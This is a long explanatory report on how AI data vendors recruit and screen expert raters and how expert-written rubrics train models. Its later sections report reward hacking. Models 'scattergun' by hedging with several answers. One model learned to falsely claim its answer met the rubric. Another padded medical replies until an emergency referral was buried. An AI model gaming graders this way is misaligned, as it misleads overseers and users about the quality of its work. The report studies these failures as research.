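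Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests whether AI agents can do a tax professional's work, using 50 simulated jobs and 1,789 files. In one job, a client called Anna had moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether to complete its sale in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly concluded that on either date she would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. Surge faults the agent for not warning her that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale were delayed.

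Most accountants would probably agree with Surge about Anna. In other cases, how far an adviser should go beyond the client's question is a matter of professional custom. If the same vendor's experts decide this for both the training data and the benchmark, a model scores higher partly because it does better work and partly because it has learned the vendor's idea of good work. Separating the two effects requires a test written by people who had no part in the training data.

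A vendor also has a commercial reason to publish tests that models fail, since developers may buy its data to fix the failures. The failures can still be real. Vendors have access to professionals whom a university research group would struggle to pay, and a vendor would lose credibility with expert customers if its tests proved unrealistic. Surge has also put the DAYJOB dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, where outsiders can examine it, but developers may then train on the test, deliberately or by accident.

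### What widens the supply

Vendors have strong reasons to recruit beyond the doctors, lawyers and programmers who get the most attention. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States, each with tasks that nobody has yet tested models on. Lord's example is a petroleum engineer, who uses readings from a well, old files and specialist software to decide what to do next. Little of this work is public, whereas programmers have posted an enormous amount of code and discussion, and their programs can often be checked automatically. Handshake therefore has to find people who have done the engineer's job and rebuild their working environment, with its files, software and scoring criteria.

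The market is also spreading geographically. Surge draws workers from 50 countries. Mercor opened offices in New York and London in 2026. It plans to open one in Asia in 2027 and hopes to serve Chinese model developers, among others, from there, Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. China has its own vendors, and investors valued one at $1 billion on just $30 million of orders, according to Osawa's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*. Experts from more countries could bring different professional standards, for example on when to prescribe a drug, but that depends on the project. An American developer may hire a doctor in Nairobi and still ask for answers that follow American guidelines.

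New vendors can enter without much money. By August 2026, micro1 had raised only $41.6 million, yet its annualised revenue had grown from $100 million to $500 million in eight months. Handshake grew even faster, though it already had a large membership to recruit from. Because entry is this easy, a single vendor would struggle to control the supply of experts for long.

Mercor expects its buyers to become more varied too. According to 茄子, the company forecasts that startups and large companies outside the AI industry will bring in more revenue than foundation-model developers by 2028, and that the developers' share will fall from 91 per cent to below a third by 2030. Its listed customers include the bank Citi and the investment firm Blue Owl. The forecast comes from material for investors, who worry about dependence on a few clients.

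### When a model has learned the work

Experts who teach a model to do a task may reduce the demand for their own help. Lord concedes this in principle but argues that in practice demand keeps growing, because each generation of models no longer fails on the old tasks and needs harder ones. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but vendors' revenue has so far supported his claim. However, total revenue can hide a decline in particular fields. A vendor could lose most of its basic accounting work and make up the revenue with work on oil wells, and the cuts for generalists show that demand for one kind of rater can shrink while the market booms.

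Vendors are preparing to use fewer hours of human labour per task. Handshake is developing an automatic grader called Gandalf. Mercor and Surge build environments, which are simulated workplaces where an agent can attempt a job many times and receive a score. By August 2026, Surge was marketing environments as its biggest product. Contrary Research reports that Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a single year, nearly as much as Surge's revenue in 2024. As with rubrics, experts do their work in advance, so one accountant's view of a good tax return can determine the reward for thousands of attempts.

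If Lord is right that demand moves to harder tasks, the number of people qualified for each task should fall even as vendors' networks grow. For example, far more people can check a simple tax return than can spot a missed deadline in a messy one.

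## How vendors recruit, screen and supervise experts

A vendor has to find, test and keep people who can spot that missed deadline. Some drop out at every step, and those who remain may judge differently from the rest of their profession. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, gives the fullest account of the process. It is based on interviews with more than 30 workers, most of whom asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. They were not a random sample, and people with grievances may be more willing to talk, so the interviews are better evidence of what can happen to a rater than of how often it happens.

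### Listings, interviews and credentials

Katya, a former freelance journalist, came across Mercor through another company's LinkedIn post advertising copywriting jobs. The link led to an on-camera interview with an AI called Melvin, and she closed the page because it looked like a scam. A few weeks later, still unemployed, she was invited to apply and did.

Other raters hear about the work from people they know. Mercor pays several hundred dollars for a referral, and a screenwriter whom Dzieza calls Mimi found one of its job links in a Facebook group for members of the Writers Guild of America. One of the four reporters in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* joined xAI after her brother sent her a posting. Referrals reach qualified people cheaply, but they probably favour people with similar training and similar ideas of good work.

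Melvin seemed to have read Katya's résumé and asked specific questions about it. Vendors that automate their interviews have no incentive to limit how many they hold, and Katya got three jobs from dozens of applications. Automated interviews exclude people who won't talk to a machine on camera, some of whom would presumably make good raters. They may also favour people who describe their work well, but someone who talks fluently about tax law can still miss an error in a tax return. Little is publicly known about how well interview scores predict the quality of later ratings.

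Mercor's job offer required Katya to pass a background check and install monitoring software. A credential check can cover relevant education, professional experience and familiarity with language models, the three requirements that *Eye of Judgement* (2025) lists for the experts in its test of Russian-speaking models. Lawyers needed substantial practice, while early-career scientists could qualify with publications and laboratory work. Ideally, candidates had already helped to build a training dataset. The familiarity requirement makes training easier, but it excludes professionals who avoid language models because they distrust the answers, and some of them might be the most alert graders.

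### Screening by agreement with reference answers

A qualification task tests judgement more directly. The vendor or developer chooses some items, and trusted staff or senior experts decide on a reference answer for each. Candidates answer the same items without seeing the reference answers, and the vendor rejects anyone whose share of matching answers falls below a threshold. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's raters this way, using the researchers' own judgements as the reference. After hiring, the vendor can keep checking raters by mixing items with known answers into their ordinary work.

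Suppose a test has 20 pairs of answers to tax questions, and candidates must match the reference on at least 16. The reference is right about all 14 routine pairs but wrong about four of the six contested ones, perhaps because the senior accountant who wrote it missed a recent change in the law.

| Candidate | Right on 14 routine pairs | Right on 6 contested pairs | Correct overall | Matches with reference | Result |
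|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant who knows the new law | 13 | 6 | 19 (95%) | 15 (75%) | Fails |
| Accountant who makes the reference's mistakes | 13 | 2 | 15 (75%) | 19 (95%) | Passes |
| Someone guessing, on average | 7 | 3 | 10 (50%) | 10 (50%) | Fails |

The test is good at removing careless raters, because someone guessing would reach 16 matches only about 0.6 per cent of the time. But it removes the best candidate and keeps one who will repeat the reference's mistakes in paid work. Lowering the pass mark to 15 would let her in, along with about 2 per cent of guessers. The vendor could drop the contested pairs, but those are the cases a developer needs experts for. A better remedy is to ask for a written reason whenever a candidate disagrees with the reference, and to have someone other than the reference's author read it. This takes more of the senior experts' time, which the test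 was meant to save.

A candidate who answers every question correctly will still fall below an 80 per cent threshold if more than a fifth of the reference answers are wrong. That error rate is unlikely for simple tasks, but it is possible for questions as hard as GPQA's if one specialist wrote the reference answers and nobody checked them.

Liu and colleagues argue that checking raters against experts, the industry's usual method of quality control, works poorly for preference labels because matters of taste have no correct answer. Suppose 70 per cent of qualified people prefer one answer and 30 per cent prefer the other. A careful rater and a careful expert, each drawn at random from this group, will agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a rater who flips a coin will agree with the expert 50 per cent of the time. Telling the careful rater from the coin-flipper, with a 5 per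 cent risk of error in each direction, would take roughly 400 checked items. The developer can't judge a rater by the finished model's performance either, because that comes late and reflects many raters' work.

Liu and colleagues propose measuring raters' consistency with themselves instead. If a careful rater repeats an earlier choice 95 per cent of the time, about ten repeated items are enough to distinguish that rater from one who chooses at random. The method does not penalise raters for unusual tastes. It is a good check for carelessness but a poor test of competence, because a rater who always picks the longer answer would also pass.

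### Onboarding and work against the clock

Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. Her next offer came at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an onboarding call 45 minutes later. She accepted and worked until she couldn't stay awake. An expert who was working a hospital shift or putting children to bed might have missed the call.

Good onboarding can reduce the disagreements that come from misread instructions. For *Eye of Judgement*, panels of experts collected obviously good texts, obviously bad ones and some that were hard to score, and wrote short notes on how to reason about the hard cases. But lawyers, scientists, designers and writers all complained to Dzieza of contradictory instructions from inexperienced managers, many of them in their twenties. Chris, who had drafted episodes of a reality television show, said that the reply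 to a clear request for guidance could be a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, captioned "Use your judgment". A manager who doesn't know the field will also struggle to tell whether a rater who departs from the instructions has made a sensible choice or a mistake.

Raters usually don't know whose model they are training. Managers give the project a codename and call the developer "the client". Raters who find out who it is aren't allowed to tell even their colleagues. This secrecy protects the developer's plans but hides context an expert might want, such as whether an answer about a drug is for patients or doctors. Matthew McMullen, an industry executive, told Dzieza that secrecy holds down pay, because raters can't prove what they have done. The secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to learn whether the same people are rating answers for several developers.

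A single task can take several hours. Some clients want only "stumpers", prompts on which their model fails. A retail expert on one such project saw her target time per task fall from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said demands had grown while pay and the time allowed had shrunk.

Mercor tracked Chris's time to the second with a program called Insightful. The company could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive, and if he didn't type for a few minutes, he got a message asking whether he had been working. An expert who spends ten minutes reading a contract could trigger the same message as one who has left the desk. Chris began switching Insightful off while he read instructions, and when a task took longer than its target time, he finished it unpaid. If many raters do this, the recorded times will be too short, and managers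 who rely on them will set targets that careful people can meet only by working for free.

Tight time limits favour raters who work fast or are willing to work unpaid. Some raters are fast because they are skilled, but in a case like Anna's condo sale, the 2027 deadline is the kind of detail a hurried accountant would miss.

Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, replied that the jobs are project-based contract work, which can "extend, pause, or end at any time" as clients' needs change. She said many complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job. Workers had filed three class-action lawsuits against Mercor in the six months before the investigation appeared, arguing that the company controls them too much to call them independent contractors.

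### Review and the secret use of AI

Once a rater submits a task, another contractor may review it, partly to check that a person did the work. Vendors forbid raters to use AI because they sell human expertise. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained instructions for their reviewers. The instructions ban AI-detection tools as unreliable and require reviewers to judge "the overall pattern, not one clue". Reviewers look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of chatbots and unusually fast work. They are not allowed to tell raters why they are suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide. This rule also leaves an expert who works quickly and has a polished style little chance to answer a false accusation.

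Two of the contractors said that people had lost their work for using AI, and one called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off". Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using AI and that it removes experts immediately after confirming a case. These accounts show that covert use happens but not how often, and reviewers are most likely to catch the least careful users. The retail expert with the shrinking deadline was more careful. She turned off Insightful, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a prompt they couldn't answer, and then asked another chatbot to make the result sound more human. Time pressure led her to do what vendors say the monitoring is meant to prevent.

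When raters secretly use AI, several judgements can be worth no more than one. If three raters are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote will be right about 90 per cent of the time. If two of them copy the same answer from a chatbot that is also right 80 per cent of the time, that answer will always win the vote, and the panel will be right only 80 per cent of the time. The raters will also agree more often, so the vendor may conclude that quality has improved. Developers also use model judges openly, but then they know to check the verdicts against people's.

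Some raters don't try to pick the better answer. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. Agreement checks should catch anyone who does this all the time, but a rater who does it only on contested items would be much harder to distinguish from one who honestly disagrees.

### Removal and selection by circumstance

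Chris saw people admit on Slack that a tricky task had taken them too long, and the next day they were gone. Raters who notice this will learn not to mention when tasks are harder than expected, even though the developer would want to know. On Surge's platform, Data Annotation Tech, workers often learn that they have lost their place only when they log in and find no tasks on their dashboard.

People also lose work for reasons unrelated to quality. A developer may order chemistry data, pause to see how it affects the model, and then ask only for organic chemists. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, in an essay excerpted by Longreads, recounts being hired for and fired from seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give "as much notice as possible" when projects change, and other companies gave similar responses.

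Such work suits people who have spare hours and no employer who forbids outside jobs, and who either urgently need money or have another income. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and full-time workers with a side job. Futurism cites a study led by the labour researcher Tim Newman, in which about 86 per cent of data workers had struggled to pay their bills in the past year and nearly a quarter relied on public assistance. The study covers data workers in general, so its figures may not hold for doctors or lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) features a hospital paediatrician in San Francisco who spends ten hours a week on the work.

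Experts can be out of work for reasons unrelated to their judgement. Chris, for example, lost his television job when the show's producers began drafting episodes with ChatGPT. But the experts available for rating work may still be younger than their profession as a whole, further from current practice, or more hostile to AI. Giving the same items to a project's raters and to a random sample of their profession would show directly whether their ratings differ, though no vendor appears to have published such a comparison.

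Small differences at each step can add up. If a profession is evenly split over a practice, and supporters are twice as likely as opponents to apply for rating work, supporters will make up 67 per cent of applicants. If the reference answers also favour the practice, so that 90 per cent of supporters pass the screen but only 60 per cent of opponents do, supporters will make up 75 per cent of the raters, which the developer could easily mistake for a professional consensus.

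### What developers and vendors disclose

Outsiders can rarely check for such a skew, because developers now disclose very little about their raters. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documentation for six model series from five companies. For InstructGPT, OpenAI described how it screened its contractors and reported that 53 per cent were based in South-East Asia and 17 per cent in the United States. Chalkidis found no further information on raters for GPT-4 and its successors. Anthropic gave similar detail about its 2022 crowdworkers, but in later documents it mostly says that outside platforms engage and manage the workers. Google mentioned diversity among raters for some projects but did not explain how it screened or trained them.

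Vendors advertise their experts' credentials. Scale claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees, and Surge mentions Supreme Court litigators. These claims describe the vendors' talent networks rather than the raters on a particular project. To learn whose judgement shaped a model, a developer or researcher would need to know who worked on the project, how many candidates failed each test and how many raters the vendor later removed.

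Academic researchers disclose more, but often omit the details that matter most for judging quality. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers described recruitment for 90.4 per cent of the tasks and annotators' expertise for 86.5 per cent, but stated for only 18.7 per cent whether annotators had been trained. The rates across the field may be lower, because the search favoured papers that emphasise human labelling. Studies that used people to evaluate models reported less than studies that used them to build datasets, and less often explained how they had recruited, trained and checked their raters.

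## How a few experts' rubrics change a model

Some experts who pass a vendor's screening write rubrics instead of choosing between two answers. A model judge applies the rubrics, and the resulting scores are used to train a model over thousands of attempts. Two vendors report that fewer than a thousand expert-written tasks can change a model's behaviour considerably, and their experiments support this. But other researchers have trained models whose rubric scores rose while their answers got worse.

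### From criteria to a reward

Each criterion in a rubric has a weight, positive for something a good answer should do and negative for a fault, and the judge marks it as met or unmet. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the marks into a reward with this formula:

R = [ Σ₊ wₖ gₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ| (1 − gₖ) ] / Σ |wₖ|

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and |wₖ| is that weight without its sign. gₖ is 1 if the judge decides the answer meets criterion k, and 0 if not. Σ₊ sums over the criteria with positive weights, Σ₋ over those with negative weights, and Σ over all of them. R, the reward for one answer, runs from 0 to 1. An answer earns points by meeting the positive criteria and by avoiding the faults that the negative criteria describe.

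Suppose an accountant writes a rubric with three criteria, all positive, for Anna's question about when to sell her condo. Answer A tells Anna that she qualifies for the tax break on either date but leaves out the 2027 deadline. Answer B warns her about the deadline but doesn't say outright that both dates qualify.

| | First expert's weight | Second expert's weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
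| 1. Says that Anna qualifies on either date | 5 | 3 | Met | Unmet |
| 2. Warns that she stops qualifying around August 2027 | 3 | 5 | Unmet | Met |
| 3. Explains the rule in plain language | 2 | 2 | Met | Met |
| Reward with the first expert's weights | | | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Reward with the second expert's weights | | | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The second expert thinks the warning matters more and swaps the first two weights, which reverses the ranking. This can happen even if the two experts agree on every point of tax law and the judge makes no mistake in either case.

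To train the model on these rewards, Mahmoud's team had it write 16 answers to each prompt and used group relative policy optimisation, an algorithm that subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. If A and B were the whole group, the average would be 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.1. A would get +1 and B −1 with the first expert's weights, and the reverse with the second's, so two defensible sets of weights would push the model equally hard in opposite directions.

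The weights that experts give to criteria seem open to dispute. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined expert-written rubrics from GDPval and from Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the less essential criteria tended to carry more weight. However, GPT-5.5 judged which criteria were essential, by playing a panel of five imaginary specialists for each task. The result shows that a strong model would often weight the criteria differently, but it doesn't show that the experts were wrong.

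### Two vendors test their own data

Surge AI trained a small model to follow long, detailed instructions. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set of 1,000 prompts, mostly business writing and scheduling, with 10 to 40 criteria each. An expert drafted each prompt and a reference answer, and the criteria were then written against that answer. A second expert reviewed the work independently, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements.

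Authors also tested each criterion on the model judge. They graded the reference answer by hand and checked that the judge agreed. Then they edited the answer to change the correct verdict and checked that the judge's verdict changed too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge flagged "his heart". The author narrowed the criterion to poetic alliteration, meaning repeated consonants at the start of stressed syllables. The judge then gave the correct verdict both when a poem met the criterion and when it didn't.

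Surge trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on about 900 of the prompts and kept the rest for testing. GPT-5-mini judged which criteria each response met, and the reward was the share met, with every criterion weighted equally. Surge also tested the trained model on two outside benchmarks, AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
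| Held-out Surge prompts, share of criteria met | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| AdvancedIF, share of tasks passed | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| MultiChallenge, share of tasks passed | 41.1% | 51.2% |

A model from the same family, about sixty times larger but without this training, met 73.9 per cent of the criteria on the held-out prompts. The largest improvement was on a part of MultiChallenge that tests whether a model still follows an instruction several turns after the user gave it. The score rose from 23.6 to 45.7 per cent, although every training prompt was a single message. Mehta and colleagues suggest that keeping track of many requirements is the same skill whether they appear in one message or across several turns. They ran the training only once, so the exact figures could shift in a repeat run.

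Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark has 480 tasks for investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers, set in simulated companies with their own files and applications. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) reports that Applied Compute, a company that trains AI agents for businesses, trained the open model GLM 4.6 with one pass through 874 other tasks from Mercor's experts.

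Before training, GLM 4.6 met every criterion on 3.8 per cent of the benchmark tasks in a single attempt, a measure called Pass@1. Its mean score, the average share of criteria met, was 12.1 per cent. After training, both figures nearly doubled, and Pass@1 in corporate law tripled. The untrained model passed about 18 of the 480 tasks and the trained one perhaps 17 more, so it still failed over nine in ten.

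In one of Mercor's examples, a company's tax status requires it to pay shareholders in proportion to their stakes. The untrained model wrote a professional-looking memo that found the company in substantial compliance, because it assumed the payments matched the stakes. The trained model read the relevant sections of the tax code, recalculated the payments and found that one shareholder had been overpaid in two years.

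Mercor has since reported gains with other models. Its *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) reports that training on 1,928 expert tasks raised the Pass@1 of the much stronger Qwen3.5-397B from 16.11 to 27.29 per cent. Mercor published the training code and the resulting model, so outsiders can test the model. To repeat the training exactly, they would also need the tasks, which Mercor sells.

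### How much of the gain is better work

Training on a few hundred to two thousand expert tasks can clearly change what a model does, but it is less clear how much of the change depends on the experts. Both vendors sell this kind of data, and neither trained the same model on generalists' rubrics for comparison. Mehta and colleagues point to *RubricBench* (2026), in which judges were more accurate with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones, but that comparison isn't between experts and generalists.

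Some of what the models learned had little to do with banking or law. In February, *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) described a second Applied Compute model, trained from GLM-4.7 on almost 2,000 tasks. Training raised the share of attempts in which the model ran code from 19 to 98 per cent and cut the steps it needed per task from 72 to 43, partly because it stopped repeating failed commands. It might have learned much of this from tasks written by any competent office worker. In the September experiment, Mercor raised a smaller model's mean reward from 22.74 to 28.69 per cent without training, by repairing faulty tools and improving the software through which the model worked.

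Another part of the gain may come from the model conforming to Mercor's idea of good work. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* advertises more than 50,000 training tasks built by "the same expert network" as the benchmark. Suppose 8 of the 10 points in a typical rubric are for things any banker would require, and the other 2 are for habits Mercor's experts happen to share, such as how they lay out a valuation. A model that learned only those habits could gain 20 percentage points without getting better at banking.

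To check for this, *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set* (Robinson, 2026) tested the second Applied Compute model on benchmarks from other organisations. On GDPval, the share of its work that won or tied rose from 55.0 to 62.7 per cent. On Toolathlon, which tests multi-step work across 32 software applications, it gained 8 percentage points. GLM 4.6 also improved on Toolathlon, from 18.8 to 25.6 per cent, after Surge trained it on rubrics in a simulated company. So conformity to a vendor's rubrics probably doesn't explain the whole gain, although the GDPval figure comes from a single run and the vendors did the testing. The Applied Compute model's score on GPQA did not change significantly, which is consistent with it having learned working habits more than new knowledge.

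Robinson also reports a gain of 5.7 points on APEX, another Mercor benchmark. The effect was strongest in medicine, which the training tasks had not covered. In one case, GLM-4.7 recommended a colonoscopy without specifying biopsies, while the trained model included such details. A doctor might well want them, but adding detail is also an easy way to score points on a rubric.

Mercor found a serious case of this in July. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) call it "scattergunning" in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*. A model scatterguns when it gives several answers where the files support only one. The benchmark's criteria checked only whether the correct information was present, so a model that gave two valuations of a company would pass if either was right, although a banker would have to choose one. Mercor had its experts audit the tasks again, told models not to hedge, and trained its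 judge to give hedged answers no credit. Some older models still incurred penalties of over 20 per cent on Pass@1 despite the instruction not to hedge.

In February, Foody and colleagues had considered this possibility. The trained model's final answers were about three times as long as GLM-4.7's. Foody and colleagues called this a moderate increase and took it as a sign that the model was not scattergunning. Length is weak evidence either way, since a hedge can fit in a single sentence. Mercor measured the gains described above with the original benchmark, so hedging may account for some of them.

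### Higher scores and worse answers

Scattergunning is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure. Mahmoud's team at Scale AI distinguishes two causes. The judge may credit answers that don't meet the criteria, or the criteria may leave out something important.

To study the mistakes a judge model makes, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, once with the fairly weak GPT-4o-mini as judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they had three leading models check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. With the weak judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. The most common mistake was to mark a two-part criterion as met when the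 answer satisfied only one part. For example, if a criterion required both a drug's dose and its daily maximum, the judge might accept an answer that gave only the dose.

A better judge cannot make up for criteria missing from the rubric. When the three leading models compared the original medical model with the one trained under the strong judge, they chose the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts if given the rubric, but the original on 78.4 per cent without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate and 2.91 points less concise. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, which are much easier to list than all the ways an answer could mislead.

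The rubrics behind this finding came from RubricHub, a dataset that language models generated, so the finding is weaker evidence against experts than if experts had written them. But physicians' rubrics show the same tendency. The corresponding figure is 76 per cent in HealthBench, a medical benchmark for which physicians wrote the criteria.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that training can raise a model's score on one set of medical criteria while lowering it on another. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts and tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The first set is specific to each case and mostly measures how much the answer covers. The second contains consensus criteria, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. After training, the score on the case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the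 consensus criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text.

The researchers blame the weighted sum, because it lets minor items make up for a missed decision. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling a parent to go to hospital and 2 points for each of twelve smaller items, for a total of 34. A long answer that covers every smaller item but omits the hospital scores 24/34, or 0.71. A short answer that sends the parent to hospital and covers four smaller items scores 18/34, or 0.53. Suppose the rubric's writer then groups the hospital advice with those four items and gives the group's 18 points only if the answer meets all five. The other eight items form a second group worth 16 points. The short answer still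 scores 0.53, but the long one drops to 0.47.

They also tested the incentive directly by editing the untrained model's answers and scoring them again. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. They then trained the model with several alternatives.

| Training reward | Consensus criteria | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
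| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled in weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, maximum answer length halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must be met in full | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with explicit grounds for failure | 36.8 | 35.0 |

An expert who saw the problem would naturally give the crucial criterion more weight, but that did not help. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss, but even the best version remained well below the untrained model. These scores came from a model judge, though it agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with one another. The problem also depends on the subject, since the same kind of training in writing improved the answers on the corresponding measure.

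As another remedy, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring each training step on a random subset of the criteria, so that a model gains less from a fixed template. These remedies don't detect whether a given model has already gone wrong. The easiest check is probably a blind comparison in which the judge never sees the rubric. Surge's researchers instead read a sample of answers from before and after training and noticed no systematic decline, but a blind comparison would have been more convincing.

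### Criteria that miss what the expert meant

A rubric can seem complete until someone attempts the task. *RubricCraft* (2026) describes a user who wants a Total column added to one sheet of a sales workbook and the other sheets left alone. The rubric requires a column labelled Total, correct sums, and no changes to other sheets. One attempt uses formulas. A second pastes in the same numbers as fixed values. It meets all three criteria, but its totals will be wrong as soon as someone corrects a sales figure. A third uses formulas but restyles a header on another sheet, and the judge has to guess whether that counts as a change. An expert would spot both problems on seeing the attempts, but could easily miss them when writing the rubric.

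Surge's rubric writers read several models' answers before writing any criteria, and restate in their own words what the user wants. Mehta and colleagues describe someone who summarises an economics article in fluent Spanish and asks for help improving their Spanish. A rubric based on the request alone might reward lists of beginner's vocabulary.

Reading answers before writing a rubric reveals only the faults of existing models, and training can produce new ones. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model learned to claim that its answer satisfied the rubric, even when the answer lacked the derivation or explanation the user had asked for. The judge could still give such answers high scores. After 600 training steps, a keyword search flagged claims of this kind in 3,082 of 4,096 answers. A rubric writer who had read only the original model's answers would have had little reason to include a criterion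 against such claims.

Experts may also recognise quality that they cannot put into criteria. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers used models to write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. Practising attorneys scored the answers against rubrics and also picked the better answer from pairs. The ranking from their choices had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for their rubric scores. If these results hold more widely, a developer who asks lawyers for rubrics may be getting a poor record of what they know.

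One reason to be cautious about that conclusion is that the researchers decided which answers were meant to be better. They also deliberately separated the levels of quality, and those differences may be easier to see side by side than the ones that matter in practice. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, treats the result as an objection to one way of using rubrics. It cites work on US law exams in which a judge that used the rubric to compare pairs of answers did as well as one that scored each answer separately. A developer could therefore keep the rubric and have the judge compare answers.

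### One rubric and one preference label

A reward model is trained on all the raters' preference labels together. InstructGPT's rankings covered about 33,000 prompts, with at least six pairs of responses for each, so each choice was one of at least about 198,000. If a rater made an odd choice, other raters' choices on similar prompts would mostly outweigh it.

A single rubric normally sets the standard for all answers to a prompt. In Mahmoud's experiments, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt in each of five passes through the data, so one rubric determined the reward for 80 answers. With about 26 criteria per rubric, that required roughly 2,100 judgments of whether a criterion was met. Each of Surge's 900 rubrics also covers about 37 times as large a share of the training prompts as each ranked prompt did for InstructGPT. The comparison is rough because a rubric takes much more work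 than a ranking.

A rubric scores only answers to its own prompt, while a reward model applies what it has learned from a preference label to prompts that nobody has rated. But a model trained with rubrics can still apply behavior it learned on one prompt to others, as Surge's model did when it kept following instructions across long conversations.

A careless preference label adds a little noise to the reward model, but a careless criterion rewards the model every time it exploits the mistake, and the model has 80 attempts in which to find an exploit. If one expert writes 30 of 900 rubrics and always rewards an unusual practice, the model gets points for that practice on 3.3 per cent of the prompts, where no other rater's choices can offset it. Surge's second reviewer might object, but only if that reviewer would have done the work differently.

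## How much experts disagree

A second reviewer is more likely to object to an expert's rubric in a field where experts often disagree. Researchers have measured this disagreement for office work, research reports, medical advice and exam questions. Two experts usually agree on 70 to 80 per cent of items when a task calls for judgement, and almost always agree when they only have to check whether a document contains a particular figure.

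### Agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be high simply because one verdict is common. In the invented example below, two doctors each mark two batches of 100 answers to medical questions as safe or unsafe. The first batch is mostly safe answers, and the second is mixed.

| | Both say safe | Both say unsafe | Split | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
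|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly safe batch | 82 | 2 | 16 | 84% | 82% | 0.11 |
| Mixed batch | 42 | 42 | 16 | 84% | 50% | 0.68 |

In the mostly safe batch, each doctor marks 90 answers as safe, and two people who did that at random would agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The low kappa for the mostly safe batch reflects a disagreement that would matter to a developer, since each doctor called ten answers unsafe but they agreed on only two of them. Fleiss' kappa applies a similar correction to three or more raters.

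### Choosing between two pieces of work

*GDPval* reports 71 per cent agreement between experts and 66 per cent between the automated grader and an expert. OpenAI had each model attempt each of the 220 public tasks three times, and three experts from the relevant occupation compared each attempt with a professional's work. Grading a task for the first time took an expert 109 minutes on average. A preference for the model's work scored 1, a tie 0.5 and a preference for the human's work 0. Agreement was 1 minus the difference between two scores, so if one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner, that counted as half an agreement.

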